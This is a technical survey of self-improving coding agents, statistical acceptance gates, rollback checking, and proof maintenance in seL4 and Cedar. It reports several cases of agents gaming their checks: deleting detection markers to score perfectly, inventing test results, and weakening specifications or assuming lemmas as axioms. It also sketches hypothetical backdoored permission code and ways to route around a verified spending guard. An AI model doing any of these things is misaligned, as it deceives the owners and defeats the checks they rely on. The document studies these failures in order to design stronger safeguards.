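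The improved harnesses sometimes helped other models too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5% on SWE-bench with the harness evolved on that benchmark, against 19.0% with the original harness. The harness evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%, which could easily be noise.

Later systems mostly change how the search uses its evidence. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates a potential parent by its descendants' results as well as its own. Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants 40 of 100, while agent B solved 10 of 20 and its descendants 65 of 100. A has the better individual score, but B and its descendants together solved 62.5% of their tasks, compared with 43% for A and its descendants, so the search will usually build on B. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) also lets an agent compare its failure with another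 agent's attempt at the same task. It raised the score of a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot by changing only the harness.

Other designs let the agent edit more of the process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists Hyperagents and Gödel Agent as systems whose procedure for making changes is itself editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent as rewriting its tools while working on a task.

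### A perfect score without a repair

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also used their system to try to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text, such as a report that all tests had passed when none had been run. To detect this, the harness put special markers in its record whenever a tool actually ran, and a scoring function searched the model's own text for those markers, which would appear there only if the model had imitated a tool call.

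One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by finding and removing some of the invented output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two self-edits in its lineage. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers used to detect invented output, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone. The model still invented results, but the scoring function could no longer detect them.

This kind of cheating was less common when the researchers hid the scoring function from the agents, but it still happened because the function depended on evidence that passed through code the agents could edit. Any score has this weakness if the agent can change how faults are recorded.

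An agent can also get around a proof by changing code the proof doesn't cover. For example, the spending guard's proof covers only the charges that reach the guard, so an agent that can edit the routine that sends them there could withhold every tenth charge and overspend.

### What 300 passed tests establish

If a patch fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, it passes *n* independent random tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. So if a patch passes all 300 tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. This bound is roughly 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that a permission check fails less than once in a million requests, the tester would need about three million tests without a failure.

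The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. The faulty guard that skips its check for small charges fails on only about one in 20,000 random inputs, so it would very probably pass all 300 tests, and the conclusion that it fails on fewer than 1% of inputs would be correct. But an agent that has nearly used up its budget and keeps making small purchases triggers the fault repeatedly, and anyone who can influence what the agent buys could make this happen.

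The risk of accepting a bad patch also grows with the number of attempts, as in Yudkowsky's argument for proof. If an agent proposes 20 patches that each fail on 1% of inputs, and each patch is run on 300 fresh tests, the chance that at least one patch passes all of its tests is about 63%. If the tests are the same every time, the agent can also adapt to them.

### An error budget for the whole run

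The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues addresses the risk that, over many attempts, a change that is no better will pass by chance. It can work with any method of proposing changes. Before each test, a gate freezes the candidate and the current version and sets aside part of a fixed error budget. It then compares the two on fresh examples and installs the candidate only if a statistical test certifies that it is better.

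For attempt *k*, the gate sets an error level αₖ, the greatest chance it will tolerate of accepting a candidate that is no better. The levels must add up to at most the total budget δ. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

```
P(the run ever installs a change that is no improvement)  ≤  α1 + α2 + α3 + ...  ≤  δ
```

This holds even though each candidate depends on what happened earlier, as long as the test for each attempt is valid given that history.

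The original version split the budget in proportion to 1/*k*², and the revised paper mostly uses δ/[*k*(*k*+1)]. With a total of 0.05, the levels are:

| Attempt | Split by 1/*k*² | Split by 1/[*k*(*k*+1)] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0304 | 0.0250 |
| 2 | 0.0076 | 0.0083 |
| 10 | 0.000304 | 0.000455 |

Rejected candidates also use up their share, and restarting the program must not reset the count. Otherwise an agent could keep resubmitting a useless patch until it passed a test by chance.

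Later changes therefore need stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a sample size that is sufficient for a simple test. If a candidate is truly 10 percentage points better and the owner wants an 80% chance of accepting it, about 2,000 paired comparisons are enough on the first attempt and about 3,300 on the tenth. More efficient tests need fewer, but the Darwin Gödel Machine never scored an agent on more than 200 SWE-bench tasks during its search.

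Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a small numerical problem where they could compute the true value of every change. A quick screen on eight examples accepted at least one change that was no improvement in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted no such changes and had a slightly higher final success rate (77.7%, compared with 75.8%), but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test for each change, with no overall error budget, also accepted no such changes and needed slightly fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine. In their synthetic runs, the overall budget reduced errors from 3.35–3.95% of runs to 0.15–0.20%. But nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, and the stricter gate also rejected more real improvements.

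They also trained an image classifier this way. In 25,000 paired comparisons, only the first candidate was right in 3,941 cases and only the old version in 954, so the gate installed the candidate. The second candidate had scored 0.4 points higher in development, but the corresponding counts were 401 and 405, so the gate kept the current version. These results show that the procedure runs, but two attempts give little evidence about its long-run error rate.

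The guarantee applies to an average score. If a patch lets the agent solve 2% more tasks but also removes the permission check, the gate can correctly certify it as an improvement, because the score doesn't measure permissions. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not bound catastrophic losses.

### A protected core under editable code

Systems published in 2026 strictly separate what the agent may edit from what it may not. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) splits the harness into two layers, much as an operating system separates its kernel from ordinary programs. The editable layer, about 1,000 lines at the start, holds the prompts, tools, memory and the strategy for further self-improvement. The protected layer, about 20,000 lines, holds the credentials, the interface to the sandbox, old versions of stored files, and a history that the agent can add to but not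 delete from. It also contains a "guardian" that decides whether new code goes live.

Exo lets an agent improve during its normal work, without a separate benchmark. On held-out tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of jobs in everyday apps, self-editing cut model costs by 61% compared with the unedited starting harness, or by 43% including the cost of learning. The pass rate was 96.9% with and without self-editing.

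The default guardian only checks that the new code builds, so it won't stop many bad changes from going live. The protected layer can still preserve the evidence of a bad change and help the owner undo it. Krentsel and colleagues define the guardian as any function that returns yes or no, so an owner could have it run a verifier for some components and tests for others, but all 20,000 lines of the protected layer would still be part of the trusted base.

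*Infinity Machine* has a similar split and a stricter gate. A patch may change at most 12 files. The patched version's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, may not fall by more than 0.03 on either the tasks the agent can see or the hidden ones, and its cost may not exceed 1.5 times that of the current version. A gain above 0.3 is considered suspiciously large and triggers a review.

These margins allow for noise, but the losses they permit can add up. If the gate compares each patch only with the version before it, ten accepted patches could together lower the score by 0.3, and five could multiply the cost by more than seven. Wu and colleagues cite work by Feng, Emerson and Simon on updates to medical software, where this gradual decline is known as "bio-creep". Comparing each patch with the original version as well as the latest one would limit it.

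There is little evidence yet of how well the Infinity Machine's gate works. In the one attempt to adopt a playbook that the system had written for itself, the gate rejected the playbook on cost. In a separate, fully autonomous run, an agent wrote a score that rated worse results higher, and none of the automatic checks caught the error.

A gate also has to test more than the fault that prompted the patch. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, replays of old sessions led the gate to reject 383 rules that agents had written for themselves. Of these, 211 (55%) improved the case that had prompted them but worsened something that had worked before. The gate replayed at most two protected cases per round, so it probably missed other regressions.

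### Checking that a change can be undone

Rollback is the usual remedy for a bad patch that passes its tests, but it can also fail. Suppose a patch raises a timeout setting from 30 seconds to 60. To undo it, the harness must have saved the original value before the change. If the setting didn't exist before the patch, the harness must delete it instead, so the same undo routine has to work from different starting states.

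Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, require each self-change to come with one program that saves what the undo will need and another that carries out the undo. The checker applies the change and then the undo in many simulated starting states, and compares each result with its starting state. It also works out what the change affected without relying on the agent's list of effects, so an agent can't pass by leaving one out.

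Across 600 tasks, the model produced 281 changes that passed and 122 that didn't do what they were meant to. The other 197 were useful but could not be undone reliably. Asking the model to repair its undo programs fixed none of the 197. The main reason was that the language for writing undo programs had no commands for restoring things like files, event listeners and the order of processing steps. When Sah and colleagues added these commands, the model repaired 142 of the 143 cases that needed them. Of the 48 cases the original language could handle, it repaired 38 once the feedback showed exactly which parts of the state were wrong.

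A harness with a verified updater could have the same problem. If its undo language can't express a step, no amount of proof search will find a correct undo.

EvoUndo still relies on tests, which require an undo to succeed in at least 19 of 20 hidden states in each of two groups. By the same arithmetic as before, even 20 successes out of 20 rule out only failure rates above about 14%. The tests also run the undo immediately after the change. In practice, an agent may work for days before undoing a change, and restoring an old value could then erase legitimate updates, as with the spending counter restored from a snapshot.

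### Unsafe versions that survive

When a patch fails, the acceptance loop keeps the old version on the assumption that it is safe. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the old version is no longer safe.

One of their examples starts with a program that checks permission before every action. To save money, the agent changes it to remember the answer and check again only when the version number of its access token changes. The new version passes every test. Then the service introduces delegated permission, which someone further up the chain can revoke without changing the token's version number. The optimised program keeps acting after its permission is revoked, whereas the slower original would stop.

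The researchers let three models optimise such programs for four generations and then introduced a new rule of this kind. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 became unsafe. All the original programs remained correct.

They then ran 48 searches using the archive and scoring functions of the Darwin Gödel Machine together with an open-source search program. After the rule changed, 22 of the 48 kept selecting an unsafe program because it still had a high score from the old tests. Each of those archives already contained a correct program. When the researchers re-scored the archives under the new rule, all 48 searches selected programs that were safe on the original test suite, but 3 of these programs were still unsafe on independently written tests.

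In a related comparison, 22 of 72 histories were unsafe when the system re-checked only the programs that served as starting points for new edits. When it re-checked the program that would run, none were unsafe on the original suite and 2 were unsafe on the independent tests.

Even an up-to-date check doesn't help if the system has nothing safe to switch to. In 14 cases, the running program and both proposed repairs had failed. Keeping the running program left all 14 unsafe, while going back to the original made all 14 safe. The original was also a better starting point for repairs. After six generations, editing the current version left 14 of 42 failed programs unsafe, while editing the original left one.

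Proof-based updating needs the same precautions. Suppose an owner lowers a spending limit from 10,000 cents to 5,000. The installed guard has a valid proof for the old limit, but the ordinary rule keeps it running if the agent's next patch fails. The updater should recheck the running version whenever the specification changes. If it fails, the updater should switch to a simpler version that passes, or pause the agent if none does.

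These precautions didn't cancel the benefits of self-improvement. In the main experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that full checking, or rollback to a version that passed the current checks, ended with fully correct programs that cost over 43% less to run than the originals. That figure excludes the cost of the checks, so a program that runs only a few times might not save enough to offset them.

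### Why tests are still needed

Nearly half the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine generated on SWE-bench could no longer edit code properly. A check that required only a proof that they stayed within a spending limit would have accepted all of them. The system separated the useful changes from the broken ones by running the agents on real tasks.

The value of a new tool depends on how the model will use it, as with the turn limit in Shah and Kathrotia's experiment. Zhang, Hu and colleagues give the example of a test runner, which may help one model and confuse another.

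Tests can also reveal excessive caution, such as a guard that meets its specification by refusing everything. To catch this, Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted a program as fully correct only if it also completed the work it had permission to do. An owner could add such requirements to a formal specification but would have to think of them first, whereas a realistic task fails if the agent refuses to do it.

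An agent's usefulness depends mostly on its average performance, which sampling measures well. A coding agent that fails on 1% of its tasks is very useful, but a permission check that wrongly approves 1% of requests lets an attacker in after about a hundred tries.

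## seL4 and Cedar: what it costs to keep proofs valid while software changes

A proof covers only one version of the code, so each later patch needs a new or repaired proof. The seL4 and Cedar teams have dealt with this for years. seL4 is an operating-system kernel whose C code has a machine-checked proof. Cedar is Amazon's language for access rules. Cedar's developers prove theorems about a model of the software, then test the production code against that model.

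### The seL4 kernel and its proof

An operating system's kernel has full control of the hardware, so a single fault in it can do any amount of damage. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers moved everything they could, including device drivers, out of the kernel and into ordinary programs. Those programs hold capabilities, tokens that each identify an object and grant certain rights to it. The agent's owner could use capabilities to run a spending guard as a separate program whose memory the agent cannot access.

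*seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each operation does. For scheduling, it requires only that the kernel run some ready thread or an idle thread. The executable specification adds a rule for choosing the thread, by priority order with time slices. The C code implements that rule with queues and pointers. The proof assistant Isabelle checked that every step of the C code matches a step of the executable specification, and that every step of the executable specification matches one the abstract specification allows. Developers can then prove many security properties about the abstract specification alone, and they also hold for the C code, so those security proofs don't change if someone later writes a faster queue.

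The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C. The proof covered about 7,500 of them and was 200,000 lines long, about 27 lines of proof per line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.5 person-years, while the proof took about 20, including 9 for general tools and libraries. The last step of the proof, from the executable specification to C, uncovered 160 bugs, of which testing, early use and static analysis found only 16.

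The theorem assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware were correct, and it applied to a single processor. By 2021 the proof had grown to a million lines. *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification* (Klein and Kolanski, 2021) reports that it then covered three processor architectures and several security properties, and extended to the compiled binary.

### What it costs to change the kernel

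Klein and colleagues could not give a general formula for how much work it takes to redo proofs after a change, but they describe four kinds of change they made themselves.

| Change | Size of the change | Work to re-prove |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation with the same visible behaviour | Small | Low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| New system call that batches existing calls | One day to design and write | Under 1 person-week |
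| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Changed 12% of the kernel's Haskell prototype and added 37% | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities, for faster calls between programs | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The patch that added reply capabilities was small, but it violated key invariants about how the kernel used capabilities. Proofs throughout the kernel depended on those invariants, and repairing the proofs took 17% as much effort as the original proof.

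The work of keeping proofs valid comes from shared data. seL4's developers had proved about 80 invariants of the executable specification, and any operation that can modify the kernel's data must preserve every invariant on that data, including those unrelated to the operation's purpose. A hypothetical system with 40 operations and 80 invariants over shared data has 3,200 cases to prove, most of them easy. A new operation adds 80 cases and a new invariant adds 40. If the developers can divide the system into four modules with private data, each with 10 operations and 20 invariants, the total falls to 800, and a change inside one module can affect at most 200 cases.

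The length of a patch is therefore a poor guide to how much work its proof will take. Gerwin Klein (2015) wrote on the project's mailing list that predicting re-proof effort is "a bit of a black art". An agent that patches verified code will have the same difficulty.

Sometimes a better formulation of the property removes most of the work of repairing proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) include Rob Sison's report on time protection, which aims to stop programs from leaking information through timing. The project kept breaking existing correctness proofs until the researchers rethought how to verify one key aspect of time protection. This removed the main cause of the breakages.

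The verification company Galois argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that proving a system correct is "the last patch you need". Klein and colleagues note that seL4's verified code no longer gets fixes for implementation bugs, which supports the claim for that kind of patch. But in his 2015 message, Klein lists new features, simpler interfaces and better performance as continuing reasons for change. An agent usually patches itself for the same reasons.

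seL4 developers often build an experimental feature on a separate branch without verifying it, then do the proof work if the feature turns out to be worth having. An agent could likewise try a new spending guard in a sandbox with no real money and attempt a proof only for the version it wants to install.

### Cedar's proved model and tested code

A Cedar policy either grants access (`permit`) or removes it (`forbid`). One policy might let people edit documents they own, while another forbids editing documents in the trash. If an owner tries to edit their document while it is in the trash, both policies match and Cedar refuses.

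Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe a development method with two parts. First, the developers write a simple, executable model of each core component in Lean. The central decision takes only a few lines, which in simplified form are:

```
if no forbid policy matches and at least one permit policy matches
then allow
else deny
```

Cedar's developers then prove that, in the model, a matching `forbid` always overrides any `permit`, a request that matches no `permit` is refused, and the order of the policies doesn't affect the decision. The hardest theorem is that a policy accepted by the validator, which checks policies before use, will never cause a type error, such as comparing a person with a number.

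The second part is differential random testing. The developers write the production code in Rust, then run both it and the Lean model on millions of random policies, data sets and requests. If their outputs differ, at least one of them is wrong.

The production Rust code has no proof. Lean guarantees that the *model* refuses a request when a `forbid` policy matches, and the evidence for the Rust code is that it gave the same answers as the model on every input tested. Suppose a policy forbids interns from creating task lists, and the Rust code gets the membership of the interns' team wrong. The policy then fails to match and the intern's request may go through, while the theorem about the model remains true. In an actual fault of this general kind, the Rust code incorrectly implemented the `in` operation, which tests group membership. The random tests missed the fault because they never generated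 an input that triggered it.

Disselkoen and colleagues considered two ways to close this gap. One was to verify the Rust code directly, but in 2024 the tools for this couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library. The other was to compile the Lean code to C and deploy that, but few developers know Lean, and the generated C would have been hard to debug. Amazon did deploy generated code for another authorization engine. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how the developers wrote and verified that engine in Dafny, then compiled it to readable Java. They still compared it with the existing system on 10¹⁵ production samples, because a proof can't show that the specification matches what customers already rely on.

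Proving properties of a model instead of the production code takes much less work. Cedar's model has 1,673 lines and its proofs have 5,714, while the same components take about 11,600 lines of Rust. That is about half a line of proof per line of production code, compared with 27 lines for seL4. *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, reports that the largest proof, for the validator, took 18 person-days.

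### What proof and testing each found

The proofs uncovered four bugs, all in the validator. One made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Random testing had missed it because it was extremely unlikely to generate such an input. The developers found it when they couldn't complete the termination proof that Lean requires for every recursive function.

Random testing found 21 more bugs. Ten were differences between the Rust code and the model. For example, the Rust code accepted octal numbers in internet addresses and the model did not. In octal, 010 means 8, so two programs can read the same text as different addresses if only one of them accepts octal. In another case, the error was in the model, which rejected the valid address `::`. Tests of the Rust code alone found the other 11, for example by printing a policy, reading it back in and checking that nothing had changed.

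Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed. Some were in functions that the tests never called, and others appeared only with malformed policies, which the generator didn't produce. Even well-formed inputs can test very little. In a typical run of one generator, 35.5% of the policy conditions were simply "true" or "false". A newer generator reduced this to 9.7%.

The difference between testing and proof matters more when an agent writes the patch. A human team mostly needs protection from its own mistakes, but an agent that wanted to get around the permission check could write Rust code that gives the same results as the formal model except on requests whose resource name has one particular hash value. Random tests would almost certainly miss that value, while a proof of the installed code would have to cover it.

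### How Cedar's developers check a release

AWS releases no new version of Cedar unless the model, proofs and differential tests are up to date. If a patch only makes the Rust code faster, the model and its proofs stay the same, and the developer must use the tests to check that Cedar's answers haven't changed. If a patch changes what Cedar does, the developer must also update the model and repair any proof that fails. If it adds a new kind of input, the developer must update the test generator too, or the tests will never reach the new code.

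Lean takes 185 seconds to check all of Cedar's proofs and compile the models. Each group of random tests runs for six hours a day. The developers also save a small set of useful inputs from earlier runs and try them on new code immediately, which has caught several tricky bugs before the daily run.

Cedar's developers have also switched verifiers, from Dafny to Lean. *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* describes an earlier Dafny model. The team built the Lean replacement and its proofs over six months.

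### Cedar as a check on agents' tool calls

In March 2026, AWS released a service that uses Cedar to control agents' tool calls. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts each call and evaluates it against the owner's policies. The policies sit outside the agent's code, so an agent that rewrites its own harness doesn't change them. Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of a policy that permits a refund only if the user has the role `refund-agent` and the amount is below 200.

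That policy applies to each request separately, so it would allow fifty refunds of 199. To cap the total, the owner would need a trustworthy running count and a policy that refers to it. Cedar also doesn't check why the agent requested a refund, so hidden instructions in an email could prompt a call that every policy permits. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced filters meant to detect such attacks at the same gateway, but Cedar's theorems don't cover how well those filters work.

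Policies are probably the easiest part of such a system to patch with proof. Disselkoen and colleagues describe a tool that translates Cedar policies into logical formulas, so that a solver can search for a request that one set of policies allows and another refuses. If an agent proposes to raise the refund limit from 200 to 500, the solver can return a refund of 300 as a request that only the new policies allow. If the agent only tidies up the policies, the solver can prove that no decision changes, and an updater could accept the rewrite without a handwritten proof. Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough that, in principle, an algorithm can always determine whether two sets of policies make the same decisions, which isn't true of ordinary program code.

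### Why correct code can stop verifying

A proof can fail even when the code is still correct. Proof scripts refer to definitions and lemmas by name, so they break when someone renames or restates one. Klein and Kolanski recommend citing a collection of related facts, such as all the size rules, instead of the definition of one particular size, because the proof is then more likely to survive a change to that definition.

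In verifiers that rely on solvers, upgrading the solver can also break proofs. A solver uses rules of thumb to decide what to try first, and a new version may use different ones, which makes some proofs easier and stops others from working. Time limits can also cause failures, since a proof that takes 590 seconds on one machine passes under a 600-second limit but fails on a slightly slower machine.

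For an ordinary self-patch, this does little harm, since the updater rejects the patch and keeps the old version. Upgrading the verifier is more awkward because the installed guard may stop verifying even though it hasn't changed. If the updater treats that as a safety failure, it may pause an agent whose guard still works. The owner can instead keep the old verifier and the proof it accepted until someone repairs the proof. The exception is an upgrade that fixes a soundness bug, because the old verifier may have wrongly accepted the proof.

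Klein and Kolanski's team checks the seL4 proofs automatically after changes to the code or proofs, and records which proof version belongs to which code version. An agent's updater would need the same record, plus the verifier's version.

### Agents that repair proofs

Several people published first-hand accounts in 2026 of using AI agents for this work. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes returning to memory-handling code he had verified seven years earlier in SPARK, a language designed for proof. The code was still correct, but the latest prover no longer accepted it. He expected the repair to take several days and kept putting it off. An agent finished it in about an hour with a few high-level hints. He then asked it to make the proofs easier to find, and it cut the time limit from 600 seconds to 120. Ochem is chief product officer at AdaCore, which sells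 SPARK tools. The task also suited an agent unusually well, because the old code already contained assertions explaining why it was correct and the prover identified each failing check.

*Are we formal proofs yet* (Spiwack, 2026) reports a more mixed experience. Spiwack wrote the specifications for a small logic solver in the Rocq proof assistant (formerly Coq) and let an agent write nearly everything else. The agent was good at updating the proofs affected by a code change. When a proof needed a missing lemma, the agent often added it to another file where it belonged, which conventional proof automation doesn't do.

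But the agent also altered his specifications and assumed lemmas as axioms instead of proving them. Once it duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a refactored version was correct. Spiwack recommends keeping the statements that matter apart from the proofs, so that changes to them are easy to notice. In *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026), GPT-5.2 proposed repairs to an old Isabelle project, Isabelle checked the proofs, and a separate tool checked changes to the project's files against contracts. The stored specification in the acceptance loop serves the same purpose as those contracts.

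Repairing proofs with agents still takes a lot of model usage and human work. Spiwack usually ran through his weekly model usage allowance in less than two days, and he guesses that the proofs cost about a hundred times as much to generate as the program. He also cites a verified garbage collector that agents helped port from one version of the F* language to another, which took far less human work than a manual port but still a lot.

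Agents may help less with changes like reply capabilities. The system in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) writes complete Isabelle proofs for seL4 when given a theorem and its context, and *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports success on up to 77.6% of the theorems in an seL4 benchmark. In both cases, somebody has already stated the theorem, whereas a cross-cutting change requires new invariants, and the right ones are hard to find. Spiwack's main invariant was about 50 lines long, and because he left parts out at first, the agent spent a long time trying to prove a false statement. In *Proofs Promptly* (2026), Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues also favour having agents do most of the proof work while a human expert stays involved.

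### The size of a practical self-patch

A verified self-patch works best when it changes a small module with a stable interface. Re-proving seL4 after local optimisations took little effort because nothing outside the changed code depended on how it worked. Spiwack found that his agent, like a human programmer, did best with small, well-isolated units.

In the spending guard example, the payment code relies only on the guard's interface, which guarantees that total approved charges never exceed the limit. The agent can therefore replace the guard's internals and re-prove only the guard. But suppose a log checker's proof relies on `spent` being equal to the sum of all approved charges. The refund patch makes that false, so adding a few lines to the guard also breaks a proof in another module. In a large harness, dozens of proofs could depend on such a fact.

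An owner can avoid most of this by fixing in advance each module's interface, meaning the behavior other modules can rely on, and letting the agent edit only the code that implements it. A patch that needs a different interface would go to a person, who can judge whether it is worth the extra proof work. Choosing interfaces that will last takes experience, and Klein and Kolanski warn that modularity can conflict with performance. An agent whose only goal is a faster harness will therefore tend to propose patches that cross module boundaries.

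## How often AI systems can write code together with its specification and proof

If a module's owner has already set its specification, an agent patching the module only has to write code and a proof. For a new module, somebody also has to turn a plain-language request into a specification. In tests from 2026, language models were far better at writing code than at writing specifications or proofs. The strongest model in one large benchmark solved almost every problem when it only had to write code, but produced a correct specification, program and proof together for fewer than 7% of them. Agents that can read the verifier's errors and try again do much better, and they succeed almost every time on some sets of easier tasks.

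### What the success rates measure

Published success rates cover three tasks of very different difficulty. In the proof-only task, the model receives a specification and finished code, and adds whatever the verifier needs to prove that the code meets the specification. Ochem's agent did this when it repaired the proofs of his old SPARK code. In the code-and-proof task, the model receives only the specification and writes both the code and the proof. An agent does this when it replaces the inside of the spending guard. In the full task, the model starts from plain language and writes the specification too. An agent would have to do this to build a component that nobody has specified, and its owner would then have to judge whether the specification covers enough.

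### VeriContest: a single attempt at each task

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, tested ten models on 1,006 problems from the programming-contest sites LeetCode and Codeforces. The programs are in Rust, and Verus checks the proofs. Each model saw one worked example and had one attempt per problem. GPT-5.5 had these success rates:

| The model receives | It must write | Success rate |
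|---|---|---|
| Plain-language description | Code | 97.51% |
| Plain-language description | Specification | 57.16% |
| Specification | Code | 77.44% |
| Specification and code | Proof | 13.82% |
| Plain-language description | Specification, code and proof | 6.76% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest score in every row except code from a specification, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 led with 82.01%. Code counted as correct if it passed the tests, which averaged about 250 per problem. A specification had to agree with one that experts had checked. Verus checked the proofs with its commands for skipping a proof turned off.

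GPT-5.5's low overall success rate is mostly due to its low success rate on proofs. If success on the specification, the code and the proof were independent, it would complete all three on about 7.7% of problems, close to the 6.76% it achieved. Proofs are also longer than the programs. The median problem has 33 lines of code and 94 lines of proof, and the longest proof has 1,769 lines.

Adding a formal specification to the plain-language description made models' code worse. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.51% to 84.49%. Models often copied `int` and `nat`, number types that Verus allows only in specifications and proofs, into code that has to run. Xie and colleagues suspect that models were trained on many programming problems in plain language but few with formal specifications. This kind of mistake should matter less when an agent can compile and revise its code, because the compiler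 reports it immediately.

Feedback also helps with proofs. On a subset of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 found an accepted proof for 20.5% in ten independent attempts. When it could instead revise a failed proof for up to ten rounds, using Verus's error messages, it reached 48.5%. The gain shrank with each extra round, from 7 percentage points in the second to 1.5 in the tenth.

These rates would probably all be lower on contest problems in general. Xie and colleagues left out problems that need floating-point numbers or data structures such as priority queues, which Verus handles poorly or not at all. They also discarded any problem that still had no proof after about 40 minutes of work by a coding agent and, where necessary, a human expert. Newer models may do better, since all ten models date from April 2026 or earlier.

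### Automated solvers and interactive proof

Unlike VeriContest, the AlgoVeri benchmark tests the code-and-proof task, which is the usual one for a self-patch. Zhao and colleagues wrote matching specifications for 77 textbook algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean, so that differences in success would come from the verifier, not the problem. The models could revise their work after seeing errors.

| Model | Attempts and repair rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
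|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1 attempt, 8 rounds | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 attempt, 15 rounds | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 attempts, 15 rounds each | 28.6% | 10.4% | 14.3% |

These figures exclude solutions that the verifier accepted but another language model rejected for cheating or using a different algorithm from the one requested. Without this filter, Gemini 3 Flash's rate in Dafny would be 55.8%. Some of the rejected programs used the proof-skipping commands described earlier. Others proved a simpler algorithm than the task asked for, which would at worst make a spending guard slow.

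Dafny and Lean differ in how much of a proof they automate. In both, proving a claim about a program with a loop involves showing that the invariant holds before the loop, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition at the end. The solver behind Dafny and Verus tries to prove each of these statements automatically, and the author adds hints, such as an intermediate fact, where it fails. Lean's automation handles fewer of the statements that programs produce, so it leaves more of the steps to the author.

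*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the limits of automated proof. A short program tests whether *n* is prime by trying the divisors 2, 3, 4 and so on, up to √*n*. The verifier turns the claim that the program is correct into 15 statements and proves 14 of them automatically. The remaining statement is that if no number from 2 to √*n* divides *n*, then *n* is prime. This is true because divisors come in pairs whose product is *n*, and the smaller of the two is at most √*n*. The automation didn't find this argument, so a person or a model has to write it.

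Models also had different difficulties in each language. In Dafny, they could usually write valid code and spend their repair rounds on the logic. In Verus, they often wrote code that the tool couldn't parse, and in Lean they struggled to find the right proof steps and sometimes cited lemmas that don't exist. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Lean, because some specifications had to be written in a style that doesn't suit it to keep them identical across languages. The numbers are also small, since 7.8% of 77 algorithms is six and 14.3% is eleven.

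How often models succeed depends as much on the kind of property as on the verifier. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, models did reasonably well on sorting and basic data structures, and badly on graph algorithms and balanced trees. A red-black tree, for example, stays balanced by colouring its nodes and keeping the same number of black nodes on every path from the root to the bottom. It is fairly easy to prove that one local rearrangement keeps the entries in order, but much harder to prove that an insertion preserves the count on every path. seL4's reply capabilities took so much effort to verify for the same reason: a small operation has to preserve a property of the whole structure. VeriCoding, an earlier benchmark, produced success rates above 80% in Dafny, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap between those rates and their own to VeriCoding's many simple tasks.

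The spending guard needs only addition and comparison, which solvers handle well. AI systems' success rates on simple Dafny tasks are therefore a better guide to how often they could write and prove the guard than their success rates on red-black trees in Lean.

A verifier can also combine both methods. Feng and colleagues' LeetProof system tries automated tools on each statement, then has a language model write Lean proofs for the rest. It first tests these remaining statements on random inputs to weed out false loop invariants, which is much cheaper than having a model try to prove them. With GPT-5.2 and a budget of $5 per problem, LeetProof fully proved its solutions to 28 of 50 LeetCode problems. When the same model wrote Lean programs and proofs directly, it fully proved 17. On another 18 problems, LeetProof used up its budget with some statements unproved, but further interactive work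 could complete all of those proofs.

### Splitting a proof into lemmas

A long proof is hard to write in one go because a single bad step makes the verifier reject all of it. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters, to break the goal into lemmas first. The model works on finished Lean programs.

1. The model proposes several lemmas and a proof that they imply the goal. Lean checks this proof, taking the lemmas as given.
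2. A random tester looks for an input that makes one of the lemmas false. Without this step, the model could propose an impossible lemma, such as "the list is empty and its length is greater than 0", from which any goal follows.
3. The system scores the split by how much simpler the lemmas are than the goal.
4. It picks the unproved statement with the most logical and arithmetic operators and splits that one next, until it has used up its budget or reached its limit of 32 open lemmas.
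5. The model writes a proof of each remaining lemma and revises it when Lean reports an error.

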